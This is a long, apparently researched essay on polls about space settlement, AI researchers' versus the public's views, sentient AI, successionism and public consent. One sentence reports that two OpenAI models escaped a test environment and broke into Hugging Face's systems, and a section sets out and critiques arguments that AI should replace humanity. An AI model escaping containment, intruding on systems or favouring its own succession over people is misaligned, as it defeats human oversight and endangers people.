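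In a YouGov (2021) survey of 1,312 adults, 45% of those under 35 wanted to live on Mars and 41% did not, while 80% of people aged 55 and over wanted to stay on Earth. The question guaranteed a safe trip, though Musk had said that safety was unlikely. This guarantee may explain why Mars was more popular than the moon, which is much closer and easier to leave.

Astralytical considered this 25% alongside two other polls, in which about a third of people said they would *travel* to Mars or to a colony, and concluded that tens of millions of Americans dream of living on Mars. Only YouGov's question was about living there, but the conclusion about numbers still holds. In the 2026 survey, 7% said they would definitely live in a moon colony. With over 250 million American adults, that would be more than 17 million people, and Musk needs a million for his city on Mars. Many would surely back out once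 they saw the living conditions, but a shortage of volunteers isn't the most likely obstacle.

YouGov asked people to choose between letting private firms and individuals launch passengers on their own rockets and leaving space travel to governments. People preferred allowing private launches by 43% to 33%, though far fewer (15%) would live in space permanently themselves. But the question was about transport, and someone who supports private passenger flights might still object to private settlements.

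YouGov reports that 37% of men but only 15% of women thought a moon colony was a good idea. Support was also strongly linked to national pride. Among the 38% of people who thought it very important for the United States to be a world leader in space, 44% approved of a colony, which implies that only about 15% of everyone else did.

### Last of six benefits

Global Strategy Group asked voters to rate the importance of six benefits of "the space economy", which it had defined for them as all work and services connected to space, from rockets to weather forecasts. "Expanding human presence beyond Earth" came last, with 24% calling it very important, 34% somewhat important and 42% not important.

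| Benefit of the space economy | Very important | Not important |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth and job creation | 53% | 10% |
| Improving national security | 52% | 11% |
| Advancing scientific discovery | 45% | 10% |
| Inspiring future generations | 45% | 14% |
| Improving communications | 43% | 12% |
| Expanding human presence beyond Earth | 24% | 42% |

Universe Today (2026), a space news site, reported this as voters ranking the goal of becoming a multiplanetary species at the bottom of their priorities. The survey's wording here was "human presence", which could mean a dozen scientists in a moon base. Someone who supports the base might think a city on Mars absurd, or the reverse. A goal like this can also easily rank below jobs and national security. Still, 58% called it at least somewhat important, close to the 56% in the Future of Life Institute's survey who thought space exploration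 and colonisation a good reason to build superhuman AI.

Democrats and Republicans were equally likely (25%) to call expanding human presence in space very important. In the same survey, more Democrats disliked SpaceX than liked it, while Republicans liked it by a wide margin. Opinions of Musk's company don't seem to have carried over to opinions about expanding into space.

The firm also asked voters whether humans would ever spread to other planets, and they split 51% to 49%. It asked half the sample how likely a permanent human presence on Mars was within 20 years, and 42% of them thought it likely. It asked the other half about a presence of at least a million people, and 31% of them thought that likely.

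These numbers are high. In YouGov's survey a month earlier, 36% thought it likely that anyone would be living permanently on the moon or another planet within *50* years. That prediction is much easier to fulfil, so more people should have believed it. Excluding respondents who said they weren't sure raises YouGov's figure to 44%, which is still hardly higher than the 42% for something far more difficult. Many respondents had evidently not thought about dates before and were guessing. The 34% of adults who told Pew in 2023 that people would build colonies on other planets within 50 years may have been guessing too.

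### Who would own the moon

Over two days in early 2023, 96 members of the British public discussed how people should run a space settlement once it exists, a question that polls rarely cover. *Public Dialogue on Space* (Gisborne, Mackie and colleagues, 2023) describes the workshops, which were commissioned by the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. Groups of 24 met in Wrexham, Glasgow, Leicester and Cornwall. They heard presentations, questioned specialists and then worked through four scenarios set in 2075. The props included a job board for the moon and two cardboard globes of Mars that showed different ways of dividing it between countries.

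In one scenario, workers had moved to the moon with their families and rubbish had piled up in landfills. Some participants found this very futuristic, while others were disappointed that humanity hadn't got further by then. Participants also worried about the freedom of people working on the moon. A participant in Cornwall pointed out that the only doctor in a moon settlement would have to wait for a replacement before going home.

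Participants disagreed more about ownership. Some thought that territory in space was not ours to claim and that dividing it would repeat colonialism. Others argued that nobody would invest in a site they might lose. A middle group disliked ownership but thought it inevitable, so they wanted rules in place before the rush to claim land began. Participants often suggested replacing ownership with licences that an international authority could grant and revoke.

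Most American voters also oppose ownership of territory in space. In Global Strategy Group's survey, 41% thought no country or company should own territory or control resources there, and another 40% would let them keep what they extracted but not own territory. Only 18% would let whoever came first claim both. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty already forbids countries from claiming territory in space.

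The British participants most liked the scenario in which governments cooperated, regulated space industries tightly and used them to fight climate change. The scenario in which private companies had taken over disappointed them, though many found it realistic. Among American voters, 41% wanted government and private companies to be equal partners in space, 34% wanted government to lead, and 13% wanted private companies to lead.

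Gisborne and colleagues spoke to 96 people, too few to measure how common each opinion is among the public, and measuring that wasn't their aim. They recruited people with varying levels of interest in space, but held the workshops in science and space centres. The scenarios also assumed activity in space, so participants discussed how to govern it rather than whether anyone should settle there.

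### Would people support settlement if they knew more?

In *The nutshell kings* (2022), the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković describes pessimism about humanity's future in space as "often feeding on the ignorance" and calls for better science education and public outreach. He compares today's sceptics to someone telling our ancestors not to leave East Africa because Alaska is cold and the Sahara is dry. He also argues against fixing the Earth first, which 58% of American voters favoured, because the Earth will always have some problems and waiting until they are solved means never going. He adds that if Mars turns out to be uninhabitable, people could live in artificial habitats or on asteroids.

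The Australian researchers made a similar but milder argument. They suggested that support for government spending on space could be lower because people don't know, for example, how much industries depend on satellites.

In both the Australian survey and Pew's, people who knew more about space were more supportive, which is some evidence that knowledge increases support. Kennedy and Tyson found that people who had heard a lot about NASA were more likely than others to give top priority to each of the nine goals, including Mars. For basic research, 59% of them did so, compared with 28% of those who had heard nothing. But people who already love space read about it, so their enthusiasm could have led to their knowledge.

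Public opinion about Apollo is hard to explain with this theory. Nearly everyone knew about the programme. In autumn 1969, 49% of Americans named the moon landing as the most outstanding event of the year, about four times as many as named any other event. More than eight in ten of those old enough later said they had watched it on television. Yet a few months after the autumn of 1969, only 39% thought the programme justified its cost.

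In April 2026, YouGov showed a random half of 1,098 people three photographs from Artemis II, and 61% of those who saw them loved or liked all three. Of everyone shown the pictures, 48% thought space missions were a good use of taxpayer money, compared with 47% of those who weren't. An effect of up to about six points could have gone undetected in a sample of that size, and photographs contain little information about costs or benefits. Still, the result gives little reason to expect beautiful pictures to persuade people that space missions are worth funding.

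The British participants learned a lot from specialists, fact sheets and one another. According to Gisborne and colleagues, all of them became engaged in the subject, and some thought the long-term benefits were worth the money. Others still objected that people who couldn't pay their bills needed the money more. Nobody polled the participants before and after, so we can't tell whether support rose or fell, but two days of information didn't remove their doubts. Gallup's experiment with "billions" also gave people a relevant fact, and support fell sharply.

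Ignorance of science cannot explain all of the scepticism that Ćirković complains about, because the authors he accuses of excessive caution include the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Steven Weinberg and the astronomer Martin Rees.

His claim about people who haven't made up their minds is better supported. With 39% unsure about a moon colony, advocates could win a majority without converting a single opponent. They would need more than three in five of the undecided, though, and people who have taken a side lean against a colony. No pollster seems to have tested how information would change these views by telling a random half of a large sample what a settlement might cost, how dangerous it might be and why its advocates think it could save the species, and then comparing their answers with the other half's.

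### Beyond the solar system

Pollsters have asked almost nothing about expansion to other stars. Tegmark's 2017 questionnaire asked whether people wanted life to spread into the cosmos, but only volunteers answered it. In Global Strategy Group's poll, 51% expected humans to reach other *planets*, but that doesn't show whether they would welcome it.

Polls about Mars are a poor guide to what people would think about settling the galaxy. Most objections to settling Mars are about public money, problems at home or not wanting to go, and these are weak objections to a project that would take thousands of years and that nobody alive would have to join. Other objections might grow stronger. Some British participants worried about colonialism on the moon, and they would have far more reason to worry about it if people settled a whole galaxy.

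Public support would also depend on whether people or robots went. In a 2004 Associated Press poll, 57% of Americans preferred sending robots to explore the moon and Mars, while 38% preferred sending astronauts, though the pollsters had first mentioned that robots might be cheaper. Preferring robots for exploration is very different from wanting them to settle space in place of humans.

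## AI researchers and the public compared

American AI experts are more than three times as likely as other Americans to expect AI to be good for the country. But they are about as likely to want more control over how AI is used in their own lives, and nearly as likely to worry that government regulation won't go far enough. Most surveys with the same questions for both groups are from 2024. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so opinion in either group may have changed.

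### Pew's experts and Pew's public

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) compares two Pew Research Center surveys. In August 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 adults from its probability panel. Between August and October, it also surveyed 1,013 U.S.-based experts, whom it found by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences.

| | AI experts | US adults |
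|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will harm me personally | 15% | 43% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |
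| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |

The widest gap between the experts and the public is over whether they expect to benefit personally from AI. The experts earn their living from AI, so some who expect to benefit may be thinking mostly of their salaries.

The experts were less likely than the public to expect AI to reduce employment overall, but 62% of them expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. On regulation, 56% of experts and about six in ten adults worried more that the government would do too little than too much.

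Pew did not weight the experts' answers, because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession, so the percentages describe only the people who replied. Most of them were men, and 63% of male experts expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36% of female experts. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that women made up only about a quarter of the sample. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%, still nearly three times the public's 17%. Even the female experts were more positive than men in the general public (22%).

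### Shared fears and a dispute about extinction

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, found a similar pattern in a more international group. In the summer of 2024 they surveyed 4,260 people working in 92 countries who had posted AI papers online. They compared the answers with those Britain's Office for National Statistics had collected from British adults a year earlier.

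Among the researchers, 9% thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public. Fewer than 1% of researchers said that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. But when asked to pick harms from a list, both groups most often chose the same three: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime.

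Many AI researchers see both large benefits and large risks. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bao, Calice and Brossard, who sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by outlook. Of the scientists, 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of the scientists were simply positive, compared with 4% of the public.

There is more disagreement about how many researchers fear human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only 3% mentioned existential risk. They concluded that researchers tend to regard AI as an ordinary technology, and that a few prominent people have distorted the public debate.

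According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its surveys, in 2023 the group asked 2,778 researchers for the probability that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% for three of the question's four slightly different wordings and 10% for the other. Researchers who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%, so the result doesn't depend on people who were already alarmed.

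Both findings can be right, because a researcher who thinks misinformation is certain and extinction a one-in-twenty chance could easily name misinformation as her main worry. The 3% also covers only replies about existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues counted replies about alignment and control, superintelligent or sentient systems, human disempowerment and general safety separately. Adding those categories brings the total to at most 12%, and probably less, since one reply could fall into several.

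Most people invited to either survey did not respond. AI Impacts had replies from 15% of the researchers it contacted and criticises O'Donovan and colleagues for getting only 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% because they counted everyone who began the questionnaire. The 4,260 people whose answers they analysed were about 4% of those invited. AI Impacts paid respondents and kept its invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views about risk.

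### Whether to build superintelligence

No published survey seems to have asked AI researchers directly whether anyone should build superintelligence. The closest is a survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Most respondents were academics, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% prioritized designing AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile", while 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly.

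The 77% may include people who want companies to build AGI but think its benefits should justify its risks. Similarly, 34% of Americans told the Future of Life Institute that they would accept superhuman AI only once it was safe. But OpenAI and other leading companies say they are pursuing AGI or something beyond it, and fewer than a quarter of the researchers surveyed thought that should come first.

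In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% of researchers agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed, though the question did not define AGI. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

The best recent evidence about company staff is "Pacing the Frontier", a petition published on 28 July 2026. It appeared shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI down. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they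 don't want a pause".

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list saved on the day of publication, with 1,134 signatures. Of these, 533 came from staff at Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. We can't tell from these numbers what share of AI company staff agree with the statement, because nobody has counted the employees who saw it and declined to sign. The differences between companies may reflect how the petition spread as much as what people believe.

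The signatories asked for less than most Americans say they want. Two months later, 77% of adults told Quinnipiac that American AI companies should slow down or stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety.

### When AI might have experiences

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about sentient AI, meaning AI with experiences of its own. The team emailed researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals, offering them $50 and not revealing the topic in advance. About 6% of those who received the email took part. The team recruited the adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched the sample to the population by age, sex, ethnic group and political affiliation.

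Respondents read that subjective experience is "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view", which covers seeing and hearing as well as feeling. Half of each group gave the probability that AI with subjective experience would exist by certain dates, while the other half gave the year by which that probability would reach a certain level.

| Median answer | AI researchers | US adults |
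|---|---|---|
| Chance that such AI already existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance that it will exist by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance that it will exist by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year by which the chance reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year by which the chance reaches 90% | 2100 | 2075 |
| Chance that it will never exist | 10% | 25% |

The two groups' forecasts are close, but the public's answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. Adults who were given dates put the chance at a median of 60% by 2100, while those who were asked for a year expected it to reach 90% by a median year of 2075. People who thought it would never happen could give a low percentage but could not express that view as a year, so the years are probably too early. The two groups' agreement on 2050 is therefore weaker evidence of a shared forecast than it looks.

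Researchers and the public differed more on what developers should do. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, and 31% disagreed. Among researchers, 17% agreed and 59% disagreed.

Bans were less popular with both groups. Among the public, 31% thought governments should ban such systems and 41% disagreed, as did 66% of researchers. Some adults apparently think developers should not build sentient AI but would not make it illegal. Each person rated only half the statements, so the 41% and 31% figures come from partly different people, and the ten-point gap between them has a margin of error of about seven points.

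Regulation had far more support than a ban. Two-thirds of the public wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, while researchers were split, 41% to 40%. Most of the public (85%) and most researchers (68%) wanted developers to start putting safeguards in place now, but the statement didn't specify whether these would protect people or the AI.

Public caution may come partly from fear, since 59% of the public thought AI with experiences would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without them, compared with 46% of researchers. The public also thought more jobs required a mind than researchers did. 68% of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist as well as a skilled human, compared with 43% of researchers. People who believe this and want nobody to build sentient AI would, in effect, be forgoing AI therapists that good, though they may not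 have realized this.

### Protecting sentient AI and banning it

The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey did not question researchers, but it covers more policies. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports three rounds of the survey, all with American adults from online panels. The Sentience Institute, a non-profit that studies moral concern for animals and AI, surveyed 1,232 people in late 2021 and asked 1,169 others the same questions in April and May 2023. Between May and July 2023, it asked another 1,099 people some of those questions and many new ones.

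Most people expressed some moral concern for AI. In 2023, 71% agreed that sentient AI deserves to be treated with respect, and 56% said the same of AI in general. But only 38% would grant sentient AI legal rights. Of the kinds of AI in the survey, people thought they should show the most concern for exact digital copies of human brains, which mind uploading is meant to produce, and the least for video game characters.

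More people also came to see AI as a threat, possibly because ChatGPT appeared between the first two rounds. The share who thought AI might harm them personally rose from 51% in 2021 to 59% in 2023. The share who thought it might harm people in the United States rose from 65% to 70%, and the share who thought it might harm future generations rose from 69% to 75%.

All the proposed bans in the 2023 surveys had majority support.

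| Proposed ban | April–May 2023 | May–July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Developing sentience in AI | 61.5% | 69.5% |
| Robot-human hybrids | 67.8% | 72.3% |
| AI-enhanced humans | 65.8% | 71.1% |
| Data centres big enough to train AI smarter than humans | not asked | 64.4% |
| Artificial general intelligence smarter than humans | not asked | 62.9% |

The widely quoted 69% support for banning sentient AI comes from the second survey of 2023. Support was eight points lower in the first, which used the same question. That difference is twice what sampling error would readily explain, and about twice the rise from 57.7% in 2021 to 61.5% in spring 2023. The second questionnaire contained more questions about AI's dangers, which may have alarmed people. If so, the other questions in a survey can affect support for a proposal more than a year and a half of news does.

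The results for "AI-enhanced humans" also seem to depend on a vague label. When Pew described a robotic exoskeleton with built-in AI, 77% of Americans favoured it for firefighters. Most of the people who wanted to ban AI-enhanced humans were probably picturing something else.

At least 32% of respondents in spring 2023 must have wanted both respect for sentient AI and a ban on creating it. These views are compatible, since someone who thinks a machine could suffer has a good reason to want nobody to make one. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on those grounds. Some respondents may also have agreed with whatever they read. In the second 2023 survey, 48% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 57% agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI systems.

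In 2024, however, Dreksler and colleagues found that only 31% of the public favoured banning AI with subjective experience. Their scale had a neutral midpoint and a "don't know" option, and 28% of the public took neither side. But even if all of those people had chosen a ban, support would have reached only 59%, below both of Anthis and colleagues' figures for 2023. Different definitions could explain some of the remaining gap. AIMS defined sentience by "happiness and suffering", whereas Dreksler and colleagues also mentioned harmless abilities such as seeing. People who join Prolific may also be less worried about AI than members of other panels. Because estimates range from 31% to 69.5%, it's unclear whether most Americans would support such a ban.

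### The case for letting AI take over

A few prominent people defend replacing humanity with AI, a view called successionism. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technological progress, has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that intelligence need not be human or even alive.

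Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains AI through rewards, set out his reasoning to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued in four steps that AI or technologically augmented humans would inevitably succeed us:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single plan on humanity.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
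4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

If governments agreed to ban superintelligence and could enforce the ban, the first step of Sutton's argument would fail and the third might too. He thinks they won't manage it. His conclusion is also less drastic than it may sound, because a world run by people with improved brains would satisfy it. He has gone further elsewhere, though. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as accepting that AI might "displace us from existence" and saying that we should not resist.

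Even if all four steps are right, they only show that succession will happen, so Sutton needs a separate argument for welcoming it. He told Patel that humanity's record is poor and that designing intelligence would be one of the great transitions in the history of the universe. He thinks we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring or as strangers. Patel accepted the four steps but wasn't reassured. He said people would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis, even though Nazis were human, so kinship alone is no reason to hand over power. He wanted AI to have sound values first. Sutton asked whether there were any values everyone could agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said that parents can still teach their children things like honesty. Sutton then suggested that any change should be voluntary.

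At a symposium he organised in New York in September 2025, AI market researcher Dan Faggella compared consciousness to a flame that humanity happens to be carrying. He argued that if AI could carry it much further and have experiences better than any of ours, we should let it.

The argument that AI could replace humanity and carry consciousness forward fails if the AI has no experiences. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the median researcher put the chance that AI will have experiences by 2100 at 70%. Assuming AI does have experiences, researchers and the public both gave a median chance of 60% that humans would be able to tell. A successionist who cares about consciousness would therefore be taking a large risk on a question that humans may be unable to answer.

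In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio also spoke of a gamble, saying that Page and Sutton wanted to play dice with humanity's future. He would make it a crime to build AI that is designed to pursue its own interests and could overpower people.

*A case against successionism for galaxy brain Gavin*, a forum post, offers an objection that a successionist could accept without favouring humans for their own sake. It argues that each human generation is similar enough to the last to keep its good qualities and different enough to improve on them. A superintelligent AI might lack that balance, or some other trait nobody thought to give it, and its civilisation could stagnate or lose whatever made it worth creating. Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, objects more directly that things are always valuable *to* someone, and that people are valuable to themselves.

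### How common is successionism?

There are no good figures for researchers. Vox reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended Faggella's symposium, and that a researcher from a major AI company said over drinks that he would be okay with humans not surviving. But not all attendees shared Faggella's view. Brad Carson, a former congressman, went to argue that AI should remain a tool. Faggella, the organiser, told him that he was "in probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you", which suggests that Faggella considers his own view rare.

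Headlines have made this view sound more common. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* describes an essay by David A. Price about people in the industry whom Price calls "cheerful apocalyptics". But Landymore writes only that some industry leaders are fairly relaxed about machines subjugating or replacing humanity, not that they hope for it.

Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of the public whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. Samuel wrote that most people are "definitely not okay with it", but she cited no poll. Tegmark's 2017 questionnaire included a gentle form of replacement among its 12 futures, but the respondents were all volunteers.

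Samuel is still very probably right. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, 66% of Americans called human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Many of the 23% who called it a bad reason may have misread the question, so it would be a mistake to count that group as successionists. A useful poll would have to distinguish between AI killing everyone and people choosing, over many generations, to have fewer children and leave the future to machines. The second might have noticeably more support.

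### Researchers don't set company goals

Researchers expect much more good from AI than the public does and are more reluctant to forbid things. Their views are closer on everyday harms and distrust of AI companies. But most of the researchers in these surveys don't work for AI companies. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% worked at universities or research organisations, and most respondents thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting priorities for AI research.

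People in industry see AI companies more favourably than academics do. McClain and colleagues found that 39% of experts at private companies had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60% of those at universities. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 39% of tech workers supported unrestricted development. Dreksler and colleagues recommend surveying staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which could give quite different results from any of these surveys.

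Even that would not show what the companies will do, because a few executives and investors set their goals. Some of those executives have views close to the public's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed "Pacing the Frontier". But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing belief in the industry that no company can risk slowing down alone, so an executive who wants a slowdown may still have the next model built.

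An employee who disagrees can sign a petition or leave. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models, left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of racing towards superintelligence that improves itself (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

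## Whether public preference should decide

Polls can show that most Americans oppose superintelligence, but not whether that opposition should stop anyone from building it. Majorities have been wrong before, and inventors have seldom asked the public for permission. But public opposition may matter more in this case, because some developers have warned that superintelligence might kill everyone, and few inventors have said that about their own products.

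### Who may take the risk

Sigal Samuel made the case for public consent in Vox in 2023. The heads of AI companies say the technology could bring mass unemployment, upend the world order or wipe out humanity. If so, everyone bears the risk, including people who never use the product. Yet a handful of chief executives decided on everyone's behalf that superintelligence should exist, and public debate moved straight to how to control it. The political theorist Elke Schwarz told Samuel that a stated aim of changing everything about society should be enough to trigger democratic oversight.

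At the Pro-Human Assembly in September 2026, Bernie Sanders said that the public has had "virtually no input into the AI revolution" and that a few of the world's richest people have made virtually all the decisions, according to Common Dreams. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for strong public support before anyone develops superintelligence.

The argument rests on the principle that nobody may impose a serious risk on others without their agreement. Taken literally, that would forbid driving, since every driver puts pedestrians at a small risk they never accepted. Societies allow driving because the risk is small, most people benefit, and elected governments set the rules. A workable version of the argument would therefore require a decision through democratic institutions rather than the consent of every individual. Many AI researchers think the risk from superintelligence isn't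 small, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster was at least 5% in 2023.

The inventors of the printing press and the telegraph asked nobody's permission. Samuel replies that they could hardly have consulted the public before mass communication existed, and that their inventions didn't threaten the species. Governments negotiated treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, which did. In 1967, before any country had stationed nuclear weapons in space, they agreed not to do so. These treaties are good precedents for not leaving the decision to companies, but weaker precedents for following polls, because diplomats negotiated them and no government put them to a worldwide vote.

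"Everyone" also includes many more people than just Americans. Samuel quotes the anthropologist Kathryn Denning, who asked in a debate about sending messages to aliens why her opinion should count more than a six-year-old Namibian girl's. Pollsters don't seem to have asked Namibian adults about superintelligence.

A ban on superintelligence would also bind people who haven't consented to it, such as a woman dying of cancer who hopes superintelligence will find a cure. Some people will have to live with a decision they reject whichever way it goes, so consent can't mean that each person gets a veto. It can mean that everyone's vote counts equally, which is not the case when a company decides.

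### A narrow ideology?

Some critics add that these futures come from a small intellectual movement. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group together seven overlapping outlooks, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these outlooks to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, and argue that the race to build AGI has inherited that movement's aim of perfecting humanity. They want engineers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test properly.

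The science journalist Adam Becker criticizes similar targets in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He thinks more technology or more "intelligence" is unlikely to solve most of humanity's greatest problems because they are social.

Bell and Taillandier's history supports part of this criticism. In the 1920s and 1930s the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, an early transhumanist, wanted eugenics to prevent the birth of the "inevitably inefficient one per cent" of the population. Their finding that both socialist and liberal transhumanists give scientific or economic elites a vital role in choosing humanity's priorities is more relevant to consent. Bell and Taillandier call this vanguardism. Most transhumanists also expect more from re-engineering human biology than from better institutions or new forms of democracy.

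The same history makes it hard to speak of a single ideology. Haldane himself accused mainstream eugenicists of using obsolete biology to justify inequality between classes and races. Early transhumanists wanted to abolish capitalism, while many of their successors want to free it from state control.

An idea's origins don't make it wrong, and the public shares some of these goals. Most Americans in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey saw longer lives and space colonisation as good reasons to build superhuman AI, though far fewer were willing to accept the risk now. The critics' complaint about who is deciding is therefore stronger than their suggestion that only a sect could have these goals.

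In *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026) accuses Becker of contradicting himself. Ćirković argues that if superintelligence is impossible, there is no need for rules to stop companies from developing it, and that if humans will never leave Earth, space settlement can't take money from better causes. The argument about space fails because a government can easily waste a fortune on a colony that never works. The argument about superintelligence is stronger, because someone who wants a ban on the grounds that superintelligence might kill everyone has to accept that it might be possible, though a company trying to build an impossible machine could still do damage.

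Ćirković also objects that treating present-day humanity as the standard gives future people no voice. This objection applies to every company board as much as to every poll. No one can find out what future people want, partly because today's decisions will determine who they are and what they value.

He defines transhumanism very broadly, as the view that people can rationally improve the human condition by solving problems. Anyone who supports vaccination would qualify. Most of the public are probably transhumanists in that sense, but this doesn't mean they have agreed to superintelligence.

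### Test-tube babies

People who expect opposition to fade often point to in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb. In 1969, a Harris poll found that a majority of Americans thought producing test-tube babies was against God's will. Louise Brown, the first such baby, was born in England on 25 July 1978. By May 2024, according to Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*, 82% of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable and 10% thought it wrong.

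However, the change did not take decades. Kiefer (2003), in *Gallup Brain*, reports a telephone poll of 2,684 adults from 4 to 7 August 1978, less than two weeks after the birth. It found that 93% had heard of the baby, 60% favoured the procedure and 28% opposed it. When asked whether they would use it themselves if they couldn't otherwise have a child, 53% said they would and 36% said they would not. *Happy Birthday Louise*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of human genetic modification, accuses commentators of rewriting history when they say the public had to get used to IVF.

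Opinion may have shifted a lot between 1969 and 1978, but Harris and Gallup asked very different questions. Gallup asked people whether they opposed IVF because it was "not natural" or favoured it because it would help couples who could not otherwise have a child. That wording gave people a sympathetic reason to favour it, which could have moved even someone who had thought IVF was against God's will when Harris asked.

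The later comparisons have the same problem. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR* describes a significant decrease from the 28% who opposed IVF in 1978 to the 12% who told Pew in 2013 that it was morally wrong. But a person can oppose a procedure as unnatural without calling it immoral, and 46% of Pew's respondents said IVF was not a moral issue. Australian researchers gathered better evidence by repeating similar polls. According to *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*, support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001. Familiarity may well have contributed to the rise, but a very large majority already supported IVF for these couples in 1981.

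If minds changed quickly, it was probably because a healthy baby girl was born, which showed that the procedure could work. A failure would have harmed only one family. No comparable demonstration exists for superintelligence, because the feared accident would affect everyone at once.

Familiarity doesn't always make people more favourable either. Large majorities of Americans still reject human cloning, decades after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep. Americans have also grown more worried about AI since 2021, even as it has become much more familiar. IVF is a selective example because it is a technology that people came to accept.

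Even a correct prediction that the public will later approve would not amount to permission. A surgeon who operates on a patient against her will can't excuse himself by saying that patients usually approve afterwards. But the prediction is a reason not to make a ban permanent, since people who change their minds should be able to change the law.

### Is 80 years the right length for a life?

Another reply is that people oppose radical change because they are attached to whatever they already have. In one experiment, the economist Jack Knetsch gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to swap. About nine in ten kept what they had, whichever it was. Psychologists call an irrational preference for the way things are "status quo bias".

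The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect it in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Their main example was intelligence, but the test also works for lifespan:

1. Someone says that raising the average lifespan from 80 to 120 would be bad overall.
2. Ask whether lowering it to 40 would be good. Almost everyone will say that this would be bad too.
3. She must then think that the best lifespan lies somewhere near the present one.
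4. That would be a remarkable coincidence, because evolution and the current state of medicine produced the figure of 80, and neither was aiming for the ideal. Life expectancy in the United States was under 50 in 1900, and few people would now call that the right length.
5. So she owes an explanation of why the best value should be close to today's. If she has none, status quo bias is a likely reason for her view.

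Bostrom and Ord added a second version for people who think they do have an explanation. Suppose pollution is about to cut the average lifespan from 80 to 70, and doctors can restore it to 80 with a safe drug that slows ageing. Most people would want the drug. Years later the pollution clears, so people who keep taking the drug will live to 90 on average. Someone who wouldn't want everyone to stop taking it apparently thinks 90 is better than 80, and if so, they had a reason to want the drug even without the pollution.

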